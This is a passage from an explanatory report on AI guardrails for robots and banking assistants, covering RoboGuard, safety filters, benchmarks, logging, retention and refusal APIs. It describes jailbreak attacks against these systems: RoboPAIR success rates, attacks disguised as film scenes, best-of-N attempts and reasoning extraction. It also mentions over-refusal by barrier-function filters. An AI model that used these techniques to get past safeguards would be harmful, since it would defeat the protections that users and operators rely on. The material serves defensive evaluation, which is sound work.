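To test a plan, RoboGuard converts the formula into an automaton, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them. The fire-exit formula needs two states, "away from the exit" and "at the exit", and only the first is acceptable at the end. RoboGuard goes through the plan step by step, changing state when a step requires it, and accepts the plan if the last state is acceptable.

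Ravichandran and colleagues prove that RoboGuard's output always satisfies the formula, whatever the planner proposes, but the guarantee covers only the formula. If the language model fails to identify the door as a fire exit, RoboGuard will correctly enforce an incomplete set of constraints. The notation also expresses order but not duration, so the robot could wait at the exit for an hour before going to the lobby and still satisfy the constraint.

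#### What the experiments found

The team used OpenAI's GPT-4o for both the planner and the guardrail, with three rules about privacy, physical harm and hazardous areas. They tested seven harmful behaviours, including blocking an emergency exit and colliding with a person. They worded each behaviour ten ways and tried each wording in three kinds of simulated environment, for 210 trials per attack. RoboPAIR, the strongest attack, uses a language model to improve a jailbreak over several attempts.

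| Attack | Success without RoboGuard | Success with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request presented as part of a film | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared against the unguarded robot | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, told whether RoboGuard blocked each attempt | – | 2.5% |
| RoboPAIR, also given the map | – | 2.9% |
| RoboPAIR, given the constraints instead of the map | – | 3.8% |
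| RoboPAIR, given both | – | 5.2% |

The planner's own training stopped nearly all direct harmful requests but few disguised ones. RoboGuard stopped most of both, although an attacker who knew the map and the constraints succeeded about twice as often as one who knew neither. RoboGuard didn't prevent the robot from completing any of the safe tasks, such as finding a lost computer.

The team then repeated part of the test on a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot. All 35 of RoboPAIR's harmful requests succeeded without RoboGuard, and none succeeded with it. The robot also completed all ten safe tasks. These samples are small, so a guardrail that let through 5% of attacks would still have about a one-in-six chance of stopping all 35, and one that wrongly blocked a fifth of safe tasks would have about a one-in-nine chance of allowing all ten.

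Step-by-step reasoning accounts for much of RoboGuard's accuracy, but it also adds delay. Removing it raised the attack success rate from 4.3% to 12.8% in the simulated office building. Each check uses one model call and about 4,330 tokens. Ravichandran and colleagues consider this efficient enough for the robot's control loop, but they don't report the delay in seconds. If the model wrote only 300 of those tokens at 50 milliseconds each, the robot would wait 15 seconds.

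The bank could avoid most of that wait, because the constraints depend on the map, not the instruction. The language model could write them whenever the map changes, so that only the quick comparison remains when an instruction arrives. That would still be too slow to react to a person who steps out from behind a door.

#### What RoboGuard assumes

RoboGuard needs an accurate map. In one test, an attacker told the robot to find and hit a person. The map showed no people at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. Once the robot detected someone, RoboGuard added a constraint that kept the robot away from that person. If the detector had missed the person, RoboGuard would have had no basis for adding the constraint.

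An attacker could also exploit the map. The user can't write to the guardrail's language model, but someone might be able to change what the cameras detect, for example by covering the fire-exit sign. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly compromised map would cause failures and that preventing this requires separate safeguards for perception.

Some failures came from the language model's judgement. It didn't always identify a hammer as a possible weapon. The rules also need to suit the job. For a disaster-response robot, the team dropped the privacy rule, since the robot has to look for victims, and added a rule against obstructing first responders. With the new rules, RoboPAIR's success rate fell from 97.5% to 2.5%.

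RoboGuard also requires a plan made of named steps. It can reject a step such as "go to the fire exit", but it doesn't control how fast the robot drives or how close it passes to people.

### Correcting each movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements, so there may be no list of steps to check. A safety filter can instead check each movement. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of the field, describes one that makes the smallest correction needed:

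a_safe = the action a in Ω that minimises ‖a − u‖²

Here u is the movement the model outputs, and Ω is the set of movements the designer considers safe. If u is in Ω, the filter leaves it unchanged.

A common way to define Ω uses a barrier function, h, which must never fall below zero. Suppose the bank wants its robot to stay at least half a metre from people. It can set h to the distance in metres minus 0.5 and limit the robot's approach speed, in metres per second, to the value of h. Two metres from a person, the limit is 1.5 metres per second, so a proposed speed of 1 metre per second passes unchanged. At one metre, the filter cuts that speed to 0.5. At half a metre, the robot can't move any closer. This assumes the person stands still, since a person walking towards the robot would also shrink the distance.

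The calculation is simple enough to run on the robot many times a second. But the filter treats a cup of hot coffee like an empty one unless something else identifies the coffee. The survey also mentions over-refusal as a weakness of barrier functions. In a crowded corridor, for example, the bank's robot might hardly move.

Another approach, described in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026), pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simpler, verified one. The system switches to the simpler controller whenever safety is at risk. This works regardless of how developers trained the capable controller, so they can replace the AI model without redesigning the backup, provided the robot's body and surroundings stay the same.

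Both methods depend on current information about the robot's surroundings. *ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks whether changes in the camera image match the robot's own movements. If the arm has moved ten centimetres and the image hasn't changed, the image is probably old. For some faults, the system builds a corrected image and verifies the resulting movements before accepting them. When old or replayed images make recovery unreliable, it starts a limited fail-safe procedure. ActFovea raised task success by 9.8 percentage points when images arrived late and by 7.0 points when the robot's actions drifted from the commands, but these figures don't measure whether it prevented injuries.

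Other systems, such as *Pre-VLA* (2026), also check a model's actions before the robot executes them. But *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026) reviewed eleven bodies of research and found that none provides a complete layer connecting the model's output, evidence about the surroundings, physical limits and permission to act. The bank would therefore have to combine several methods itself and test whether they work together.

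### How Gemini Robotics divides the work

*Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes the first version of Google DeepMind's robot models, in which a large model in the cloud responds in under 160 milliseconds and a smaller decoder on the robot turns the response into movements. The whole process, from camera image to motor commands, takes about 250 milliseconds. Each response contains several movements, so the robot can still carry out 50 a second.

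The control rate of 50 movements a second describes how smoothly the robot moves, not how quickly it reacts. Even the first movement of a new response relies on an image 250 milliseconds old, and the robot makes 12 or 13 movements in that time. A local safety filter can correct the robot's movements using newer sensor readings.

Google DeepMind released a new family in July 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes three models:

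- Gemini Robotics ER 2 plans tasks, talks to people and monitors progress.
- Gemini Robotics 2 is a VLA that can control a whole humanoid robot.
- Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 is a more efficient VLA that runs on the robot, for places with a slow connection or none.

Parada gives no delays or control rates for the new models, so the 2025 figures may not apply to them.

#### ER 2 as a guardrail

Gemini Robotics ER 2 calls vision-language-action models as tools, so it can refuse to start an unsafe movement. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that it also stopped a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear.

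Developers can connect ER 2 to a robot's camera through a streaming service, which limits video to one frame a second, according to Google's *Robotics with streaming*. The model doesn't respond to new frames on its own, so the application has to keep sending a short prompt with the latest image, which Google calls a heartbeat. A person who steps into view just after a frame may therefore go unnoticed for a second plus the model's response time, during which the bank's robot would travel more than a metre.

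Google also requires developers to mark physical actions as "blocking", so the model waits for the robot to finish one action before choosing the next. This prevents the model from starting a second movement too early. Because the model waits during each movement, there is also a reason to have something else that can interrupt the robot.

*Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026) copies figures from a chart in which Google reported large improvements in safety. On a test of detecting people within one metre, ER 2 scored 93.0%, compared with 51.1% for the previous version, ER 1.6, but it was still wrong in about one case in 14. The model's documentation, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), forbids safety-critical uses in which a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. Google's developer guide, *Gemini Robotics ER*, makes users responsible for keeping the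 robot's surroundings safe.

The bank could use ER 2's broad understanding of a scene to keep the robot away from busy corridors. A local sensor and controller designed for the purpose should stop the robot when someone steps in front of it.

### What the ASIMOV benchmarks measure

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test whether models recognise physical danger. In the first, described in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), a model is given a scene and an instruction and must judge whether the instruction is desirable. The study also tests whether a "constitution", a written set of rules for robots, brings the model's answers closer to people's.

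Jindal and colleagues created the ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark in September 2025. For its accident scenarios, they used AI to turn reports from about 100 American hospital emergency departments into text and videos. In one scenario, a three-year-old has one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. The model must identify the likely injury and its severity, and judge whether telling the grandmother would reduce the risk. Human raters provided the correct answers.

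| Part of ASIMOV-2.0 | Example of what the model must do | Results in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 319 written scenarios | Name the likely injury and judge whether an action would help | Three leading models averaged 92.3% on the injury; the best score on the action was 74% |
| 287 short videos | Find the last moment at which a robot could prevent the injury | Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong by 0.75 seconds on average |
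| 164 images, each with a stated limit | Point to objects that the robot can safely handle | Models broke the limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

A typical limit in the third part is that the robot can lift 10 kilograms with one arm and 20 with both. The model has to estimate each object's weight from its appearance, so it can fail even if it understands the rule. The models did worst on limits involving the shape and type of the robot's gripper.

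The 0.75-second error would matter in the bank's corridor, where the robot travels 75 centimetres in that time. The average also does not distinguish between stopping too early, which is only inconvenient, and stopping too late.

Newer models follow physical limits much better. According to Utomo's copy of Google's chart, ER 2 scored 97.9% on following safety instructions, compared with 47.2% for ER 1.6. ASIMOV-2.0 also found that smaller, faster models generally recognised danger less well than larger ones, and this finding may hold up longer than the one about physical limits. GPT-5 mini scored 20% lower than GPT-5 at identifying the likely injury. More time to reason helped all the models, but a moving robot has little time to spare. The models fast enough to run on a robot are therefore the ones that most need a separate safety filter.

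ASIMOV-Agentic, released with ER 2, tests the decisions a model makes during a task. Parada's examples are refusing unsafe tool calls, predicting whether a task is possible and asking a person for help when uncertain. Making such decisions is closer to a guardrail's job than answering questions about a picture. But the benchmarks test the model's judgement, and a robot can still drop a box that its model correctly judged light enough to lift.

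### Stopping safely

The simplest safe state for many robots is to stay still. *VoLo* (2026) describes an AI agent that checks a robot about every five seconds while it works. If the agent needs to reason again during a task, it holds the robot still. This suits an arm over a table, but a humanoid that froze mid-step would fall.

Stopping can also make an approved plan unsafe. RoboGuard would approve the plan "corridor, fire exit, lobby" because the robot doesn't stay at the exit. But if the robot loses its connection partway through and halts, it may be at the exit. The bank should give it a short local routine for such cases, such as moving slowly to the nearest clear space and putting down its parcel.

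Standards for industrial robots already distinguish between kinds of stop. According to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 calls for a "normal stop" that can be used, for example, at the end of a shift. The robot has to stop safely without dropping its load. The new function should also discourage people from using the emergency stop for routine stops.

A guardrail that finds a problem with a plan should usually trigger something like a normal stop, since the robot has time to put the parcel down. The emergency stop is for immediate danger, and it should work even if the AI model, its guardrails and the network have all failed.

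### What ISO 10218:2025 requires and leaves open

ISO 10218 is an international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot itself, which ISO (2025) treats as an incomplete machine because its safety also depends on how a company installs and uses it. Part 2 covers the finished installation.

The 2025 edition is much more detailed than the previous one, from 2011. Part 1 now requires more than 20 safety functions instead of a few, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. An ISO index lists separate clauses in Part 1 for normal, operational and emergency stops and for power failures. ANSI, the American standards institute, lists cybersecurity requirements and a test for the maximum force of some robots among the main changes. Part 2 adds sections on remote control and on assessing the risk of contact between people and moving parts, according to IDEC, which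 makes industrial safety equipment.

The standard sets separate limits for force and pressure when a robot touches a person. Pressure limits are particularly important for sharp edges, and force limits usually apply to large surfaces such as the arm. These limits work well with generative models because an engineer can test whether the robot stays within them without knowing how the model makes decisions. If a separate controller keeps the arm below the force limit, a strange command from the model can't make it push harder.

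It is much harder to test whether a plan makes sense. Jindal and colleagues used ISO 10218 as a basis for ASIMOV-2.0's physical limits, but they note that such standards were written for traditional automation. An engineer can program a traditional robot's movements in advance and assess each one, but a robot that follows spoken instructions may make a plan nobody has assessed, and its plans may change when the developer updates the model. Force limits don't specify how often a guard model may miss a dangerous plan, or how much testing an update needs.

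The standard also covers only robots in industrial environments, and it excludes medical, military and police robots, among others. It may cover a warehouse robot, but it doesn't cover a helper in someone's home and probably doesn't cover the bank's office robot. Even if the bank followed the standard voluntarily, the force and pressure limits wouldn't stop its robot from driving slowly to the fire exit and waiting there.

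## What is logged and who reviews it

Someone may need to examine a guardrail's decision weeks after it was made. Suppose a customer complains that a bank's app refused her message, "He says he'll break my legs if I don't pay him by Friday." Without a record, the bank can't find out which rule blocked the message or how many other customers had the same problem.

### The contents of a useful record

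| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Time and request number | 3 November, 14:02:07, request 58213 | Finding the decision after a complaint |
| Account, stored as a code | C-4471 | Connecting repeated attempts |
| Point of the check | Customer's message | Separating the customer's words from a retrieved document |
| Policy version | Threats, version 12 | Comparing results before and after a change |
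| Rule, score and threshold | Threat, 0.74 against 0.70 | Seeing how close the decision was |
| Action | Blocked | Counting refusals |
| Delay | 64 ms | Calculating P90 and P99 latency |
| Error | None | Finding messages that nothing screened |
| Text | The message, a redacted copy, or nothing | Judging whether the decision was right |

The error field is easy to forget, but without it, a message that went unscreened because the guardrail failed open looks the same in the log as one that passed. The timestamp matters even when the log includes a policy version, because a provider such as AWS can update the underlying classifier without changing the version number.

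The text is the most useful field and the most sensitive. The other fields include the message's threat score of 0.74, but a reviewer needs the text to see that the customer was reporting a threat, not making one.

### Logging in Bedrock and Model Armor

Guardrail results from Amazon Bedrock can include the category, the confidence and the action taken. An application that calls ApplyGuardrail directly has to save these results itself. Bedrock can also record whole prompts and answers in the customer's AWS account, but only if the customer turns this on.

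Google Cloud similarly tells customers who use Model Armor with Gemini to enable Cloud Logging, Google's log service, if they want to see the screening results. Logging is especially important in "inspect only" mode, which blocks nothing. Without it, a bank using that mode may not learn what Model Armor would have blocked. When Model Armor blocks something under a floor setting, it also sends a finding to Google's security dashboard.

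One of the log labels in Google's Model Armor could mislead an investigator. In some integrations, Model Armor also screens intermediate material, such as web search results. According to Google Cloud, if that material breaks a rule, the log entry has the type SANITIZE_USER_PROMPT, as if the user's prompt had broken it. If someone hid an attack in a web page, the bank could suspect the customer whose question led the assistant to that page.

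### What block rates can and can't show

A sudden change in the block rate deserves investigation. If blocks for threats triple overnight under the same policy version, the provider may have updated its classifier, or a scam may be spreading. Breaking the rate down by rule and application helps the bank find the cause.

The block rate doesn't show how often the guardrail is wrong. A fall from 1.5% to 0.5% could mean fewer people are attempting fraud, or fraudsters have found wording the guardrail misses. To tell the difference, the bank needs people to label a sample of messages without seeing which ones the guardrail blocked.

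Suppose the guardrail screens 10,000 messages in a day and blocks 150. Reviewers read all 150 and decide that 45 should have been blocked, so 70% of the blocks were wrong. They then read a random 1,000 of the 9,850 messages that passed and find two that the guardrail should have blocked. At that rate, the guardrail missed about 20 messages that day, so it caught 45 of about 65, or about 69%.

Two is a small number to scale up from, however. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 missed messages to 71, so the guardrail may have caught anywhere from 39% to 95% of the bad messages. The share of blocks that were wrong is much easier to measure than the share of violations that the guardrail missed.

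Scores help reviewers find missed violations more efficiently. Many missed violations probably score just below the threshold, so reviewers can read more messages from that range and then correct for the uneven sampling. They should still read some low-scoring messages, since a classifier can give a violation a very low score. A stronger model can do the first round of labelling, as at Uber.

None of this works if the bank has kept only scores. A reasonable compromise is to keep the full record of every message except its text, and to keep the text only for blocked messages and a small random sample.

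### How long providers keep prompts and answers

The company that hosts the model may keep a second copy under its own rules. OpenAI's API documentation, as of November 2026, distinguishes abuse monitoring logs from application state. OpenAI uses the logs to help enforce its policies, and they may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. It keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if required by law or reasonably necessary to prevent harm. Application state is the data a feature needs to work, such as a saved conversation, and some of it stays until the customer deletes it.

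According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days unless one of several exceptions applies. If its classifiers flag a chat as violating its usage policy, it keeps the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. The same periods apply to flagged chats in its consumer apps. A false positive therefore affects privacy as well as convenience, because a harmless conversation may be stored about 24 times as long as usual.

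Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes a stricter default, under which the company doesn't retain conversation content except for its most capable models. The two accounts are compatible if "within 30 days" usually means immediately, but a bank that needs certainty should ask for a retention commitment in its contract. If the bank buys Claude through Amazon Bedrock, AWS handles the data under its own retention rules.

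When an AI model reviews a sample of suspicious traffic, Microsoft's abuse monitoring system doesn't store the prompts and answers. Human review requires storing them, which Microsoft does in the customer's own region, keeping each customer's data separate. Reviewers look up individual requests by number from secured workstations, after a team manager approves access. Microsoft's description gives no retention period for the stored data.

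| Provider | Ordinary API traffic | Flagged traffic |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to 30 days | Longer if reasonably necessary to prevent harm |
| Anthropic | Up to 30 days | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 years |
| Microsoft | Not stored for automated review | Stored for human review, with no stated period |

### Zero data retention and its exceptions

Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider doesn't keep a customer's prompts or the model's answers after responding. Guardrails that work on one request at a time can still run. OpenAI and Anthropic offer ZDR to business customers who ask for it. OpenAI makes approved customers responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies.

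"Zero" has several exceptions:

- **Features that need storage.** Anthropic's batch processing keeps data for 29 days, and its code execution tool for up to 30. Anthropic doesn't block ZDR customers from using these features, so one developer at the bank could put customers' text outside the arrangement by choosing the wrong one. OpenAI's Conversations endpoint keeps its contents until the customer deletes them.
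- **Flagged content.** Anthropic may keep a flagged session for up to two years even under ZDR. OpenAI scans uploaded images and files for child sexual abuse material and keeps any image that its classifier flags, so that a person can review it.
- **Particular models.** Anthropic requires 30 days' retention for its Fable and Mythos models, which it calls Covered Models. OpenAI can withdraw ZDR from a specific customer for specific models, with written notice, to investigate or prevent severe risks. Under the version called Safety Retention, its staff may then read content that the classifiers flag.
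- **Consumer apps.** ZDR has never applied to ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, as The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* points out.

Microsoft's nearest equivalent is modified abuse monitoring, which turns off data storage and human review. Automated review may continue, and Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without people. If Microsoft finds signs of severe or repeated abuse, it may ask the customer to accept human review again. Microsoft offers the arrangement only to customers managed by its account teams or enrolled in an eligible programme, and some advanced models have stricter criteria. An approved customer can confirm that logging is off in the settings of its Azure resource, where "ContentLogging" should be "false". If logging is on, the value doesn't appear.

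### Misuse that no single request reveals

Keeping some record of requests is most justified when an attacker can try again. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one works. Suppose a filter blocks each variation with 99% probability, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 200 gets through is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. A log would make the attack obvious because it would show nearly 200 blocks on one account in an afternoon.

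Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* uses this attack to justify the 30-day rule, which took effect in June 2026. Its other examples are state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, where each request may look innocent on its own. An attacker might ask how a login system works and later how administrators usually configure it, both of which are ordinary questions for an engineer.

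The objection to retention is that it exposes everyone's text to find a few attackers. A bank may have promised its customers that no outside company will store their messages, and stored prompts are worth stealing. Anthropic restricts access in response. By default, none of its staff can read retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them only in certain cases, such as after a flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. A customer with zero data retention (ZDR) can also turn on retention for one workspace and leave it off for the others.

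Those controls didn't satisfy many regulated companies, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. A 30-day window also limits detection, since an attacker can spread the work over several months.

### Designs that keep less

The simplest alternative is to keep scores and account codes but delete the text. This would expose the best-of-N attacker, whose requests keep getting blocked or scoring just below the threshold. It does little to detect the espionage in the example, because each question looks innocent and gets a low score, and only the wording connects them. A bank also couldn't use scores alone to distinguish a fraudster from an employee writing fraud-awareness training.

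Redaction keeps more of the meaning. In April 2026, OpenAI released a model that anyone can download and that finds personal details in text, such as names and bank account numbers, so that the user can remove them, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026). The bank could run it before storing its random sample. However, the model will miss some details, and a story can identify a person without naming them. Redaction can also remove evidence, for example if the attack is in the payee's name.

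Another design lets the customer hold the text while the provider's software searches it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed such a system, Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI's documentation listed as an option by November:

1. The customer stores its prompts and answers on infrastructure it controls.
2. OpenAI's automated systems look for patterns across related requests.
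3. If they find one, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI's staff receive only its category and severity.
4. OpenAI decides whether to act on the account. The customer can investigate in its own records and share evidence if it wants to appeal.

In a second version, OpenAI stores encrypted content on its own infrastructure but excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise.

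Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, also searches a rolling window of traffic that can stay in the customer's own cloud account. Flags go directly to the customer, whose staff investigate them. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that in the meantime, eligible customers can use the Fable models under zero data retention (ZDR) for their internal business applications.

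Both designs still need software to read the text, so they protect mainly against the provider's employees and thieves who break into its storage. They also move work to the customer. A large bank has a security team that can investigate an alert about a stolen access key, but a small firm may have nobody to do this. Sending flags to the customer is a weak defence if the customer is misusing the model, unless the provider also acts on them. OpenAI can act, but its staff see only a category and a severity, so they can't check the text to find out whether an alert is false.

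### From a flag to a decision about a person

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the systems that flag ChatGPT users include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and tools that match files against known harmful material. Trained reviewers then examine the flagged activity together with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on for closer review.

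When a violation is serious enough for a ban, OpenAI disables the account, may ban the person's other accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal. With business customers, the provider often deals with the company, which then has to find the user responsible among its own users.

US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so the company keeps images flagged as such even under zero data retention (ZDR). For threats of violence, OpenAI says it sets its own threshold for reporting. It investigates a smaller group of cases in more depth using structured criteria, and notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

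#### The Tumbler Ridge case

A mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a town of 2,700 people in British Columbia, led to a dispute over that threshold. In June 2025, OpenAI identified the suspect's ChatGPT account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*. The user had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees examined the messages and some wanted to inform the Canadian authorities. Others doubted that the case met the legal and internal standards. The company's leaders decided not to report it, and OpenAI banned the account.

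Eight people died in the attack on 10 February 2026, and at least 25 were injured. Police identified the account's owner, an 18-year-old who also died, as the suspect. OpenAI then gave the police information about the account. After the suspect's name became public, OpenAI found a second account that its system for catching returning offenders had missed.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon (O'Leary, 2026). Reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning" in what they could see in June 2025. OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user planning violence may not mention the target, means and timing. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account to the police under the new criteria.

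Solomon later said that OpenAI would also recheck old flagged cases against its new standards, but the company did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*). *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports allegations that the company's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies the claims. British Columbia has also sued OpenAI in California over the lack of a warning, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

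The automated check and the human review found the account about eight months before the attack, so better detection would not have settled whether to report it to the police. Judging the old reporting threshold fairly also requires knowing how many similar accounts belonged to people who never hurt anyone, because hindsight makes the threshold look too high. If reviewers saw 1,000 such accounts in a year and two of the owners were planning attacks, reporting all of them would send the police to 998 people who were not, some of them novelists or people in distress. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues for more openness from AI companies instead of wider reporting to the police. Published figures on flags, referrals and outcomes would at least let outsiders judge where the threshold should be.

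### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require some organisations to keep logs for high-risk AI systems, whatever their own policy is. These include systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, such as a model that scores loan applicants, although the Act excludes fraud detection from this category. The bank's support assistant probably isn't high-risk if it only answers questions and cancels payments.

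Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. The article lists specific fields, such as the start and end time of each use, only for remote biometric identification. It doesn't expressly require a credit model's logs to include the full text of every prompt, so logs without that text might be enough if they still allow proper monitoring.

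Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act require providers and deployers of high-risk systems, respectively, to keep the automatically generated logs under their control. They must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Providers develop a system, or have it developed, and put it on the market or into service under their own name, while deployers use one in their work. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model would be both. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires.

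OpenAI and Anthropic ordinarily keep API traffic for 30 days, much less than six months, so the bank would need its own log. It has some time to build one because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reported that month. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts.

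## What users and developers are told when a guardrail acts

When a guardrail stops a message from a bank's customer, the AI provider's software sends a signal to the bank's app. The signal is meant for a program to read and may be little more than a code. The customer may see a useful explanation, a vague apology or a blank screen, depending on how the bank's developers handle the signal.

### What the developer's program receives

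When Microsoft's service blocks a prompt, the call fails with error code 400, "Bad Request", which usually means the request was malformed. Microsoft's sample app prints a message that attributes the failure to the content management policy. If the filter stops the model's answer instead, the call succeeds, and the response gives "content_filter" as the reason the model stopped writing. An app that checks only for errors would present the cut-off answer as complete.

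When the guardrail intervenes, Bedrock returns the bank's prepared message in place of the model's answer. The customer gets readable text even if the developers do nothing more, but a program can process that text as if it were the model's answer. The fraud desk's summariser might file "Sorry, I can't help with that" as the summary of a customer's report unless it checks for Bedrock's notice that the guardrail intervened.

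When a guardrail blocks a response from one of Anthropic's recent models, the app receives code 200 (success) with the stop reason "refusal". If the block comes before the model writes anything, the response contains no text, so an app that checks only the code shows an empty reply. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* (as of November 2026), the response can also name one of five policy areas and include a short explanation for people to read.

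| Category | What the classifier suspects | Charge for a block before any output |
|---|---|---|
| cyber | Help with malware or with exploiting software flaws | No |
| bio | Help with biological harm, such as dangerous lab methods | Yes |
| frontier_llm | Help with developing competing AI models | Yes |
| reasoning_extraction | An attempt to make the model write out its internal reasoning | Yes |
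| general_harms | A breach of some other part of the usage policy | No |

Some refusals fit none of these, and then both the category and the explanation are empty.

The bank's own instructions can cause a reasoning_extraction refusal. If the system prompt tells the model to fill in a "reasoning" field before every answer, the classifier may block even a customer's question about opening hours. Developers who see the refusal category can then check their own prompt, which they might not otherwise suspect.

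Developers used to get less information. In September 2025, Anthropic sent the "refusal" stop reason without a category or message and told developers to write their own message. Refusals by the model itself arrived as ordinary text. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) write in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that both kinds of refusal carry the "refusal" stop reason with Fable 5. A bank that counts refusals by stop reason may therefore see them rise after switching to Fable 5, even if the new model declines no more often than the old one.

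A refused message stays in the conversation. If the app sends the customer's next question to the same model with the full history, the classifier will probably block that question too. To avoid this, the app can remove the refused message, ask the customer to edit it or send the conversation to a different model.

### Who pays for a blocked request

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it didn't charge for requests that a classifier blocked before any output. By September it was charging the normal rate for these requests in three of the five categories, to discourage people from attacking its safeguards at scale. If a classifier blocks an answer partway through, the customer pays for the input and the output already sent, whatever the category. Blocked requests also count against the customer's rate limits.

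The charge is a weak deterrent against short attacks. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, 200 versions of a 400-token request would cost 80 cents, while one refused request containing a 100,000-token scientific paper would cost a dollar. Attackers running long tasks would pay more, as would legitimate users with long documents, such as a biologist asking about a paper.

Anthropic says it chose the categories because they produce few false positives. Its developer page refers to low "volumes", while *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* refers to the lowest "rates". These measures can differ widely. If a classifier blocks ten requests a day and nine are harmless, the volume of false positives is low, but 90% of the blocks are mistakes. Neither page gives the figures.

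### Fallback step by step

Fallback gives the user an answer from a second model, usually one that is less capable and therefore less dangerous in the subject concerned. In Anthropic's own apps, as of October 2026, it works like this for Fable 5:

1. A classifier flags something the model has read. This may be the user's message, but it can also be a file, a web search result or a saved memory.
2. The app sends the request again, to one of Anthropic's Opus models. Biology questions go to Opus 5 and requests about cyberattacks to Opus 4.8.
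3. A notice tells the user that the model has changed, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it.
4. The conversation stays on the Opus model until the user switches back. If the flagged text is still in the conversation, the classifier may fire again.

Users can turn automatic switching off. A block then pauses the conversation, and they can either edit the message or choose another model.

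Suppose a bank employee asks Fable 5 to summarise a phishing email that contains malicious code. The code may trigger the cyber classifier even though the employee has typed nothing about hacking. The employee then sees a notice that explains the change of model but can't identify which line of the email caused it. A stranger could also cause the change deliberately by putting such code into a document that the bank's staff will probably open.

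The rules differ between models. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5.5 passes dual-use biology questions to Opus 5, which handles them itself under the same kind of safeguards as Opus 4.8. Both models block attempts to extract their internal reasoning, without passing the request to another model.

#### What a developer has to set up

Applications that call Claude through the API get no fallback to a second model unless the developer asks for it. On some platforms, the developer can let Anthropic choose the second model for each category or name up to three models to try in order. On other platforms, the developer's software has to send the second request. Bricken and colleagues warn that developers have to configure fallback on every call. Retry buttons and helper agents often build their own requests, which can easily omit this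 setting.

If a classifier interrupts a streamed answer, the second model continues from the text the customer has already received, so the customer reads one answer written by two models. If the answer isn't streamed, Anthropic drops the unfinished text and the second model starts the answer over.

The response names the model that finished the answer, and a marker shows where one model took over from the other. At launch, a streamed response lacked this marker if the block came before any text. Anthropic's later documentation puts the marker first in such responses. For about an hour after a switch, Anthropic may send the rest of the conversation straight to the second model, because the first would probably refuse again. These responses have no marker, so a developer can identify them only from the model's name and the usage record.

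All of this information goes to the bank's program. The API doesn't require the bank to show it to the customer, so the customer may not know about a switch that Anthropic disclosed to the developer.

Fallback also affects the bill, because the second model can't reuse the first model's cache of the conversation. Under the June 2026 rules, filling a new cache for a 100,000-token conversation would cost as much as processing 125,000 ordinary input tokens. Anthropic gives a credit that reduces this to the cost of 10,000. Some combinations, such as a retry after a Haiku 5.5 refusal, don't qualify for the credit.

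#### Sending a conversation to a more careful model

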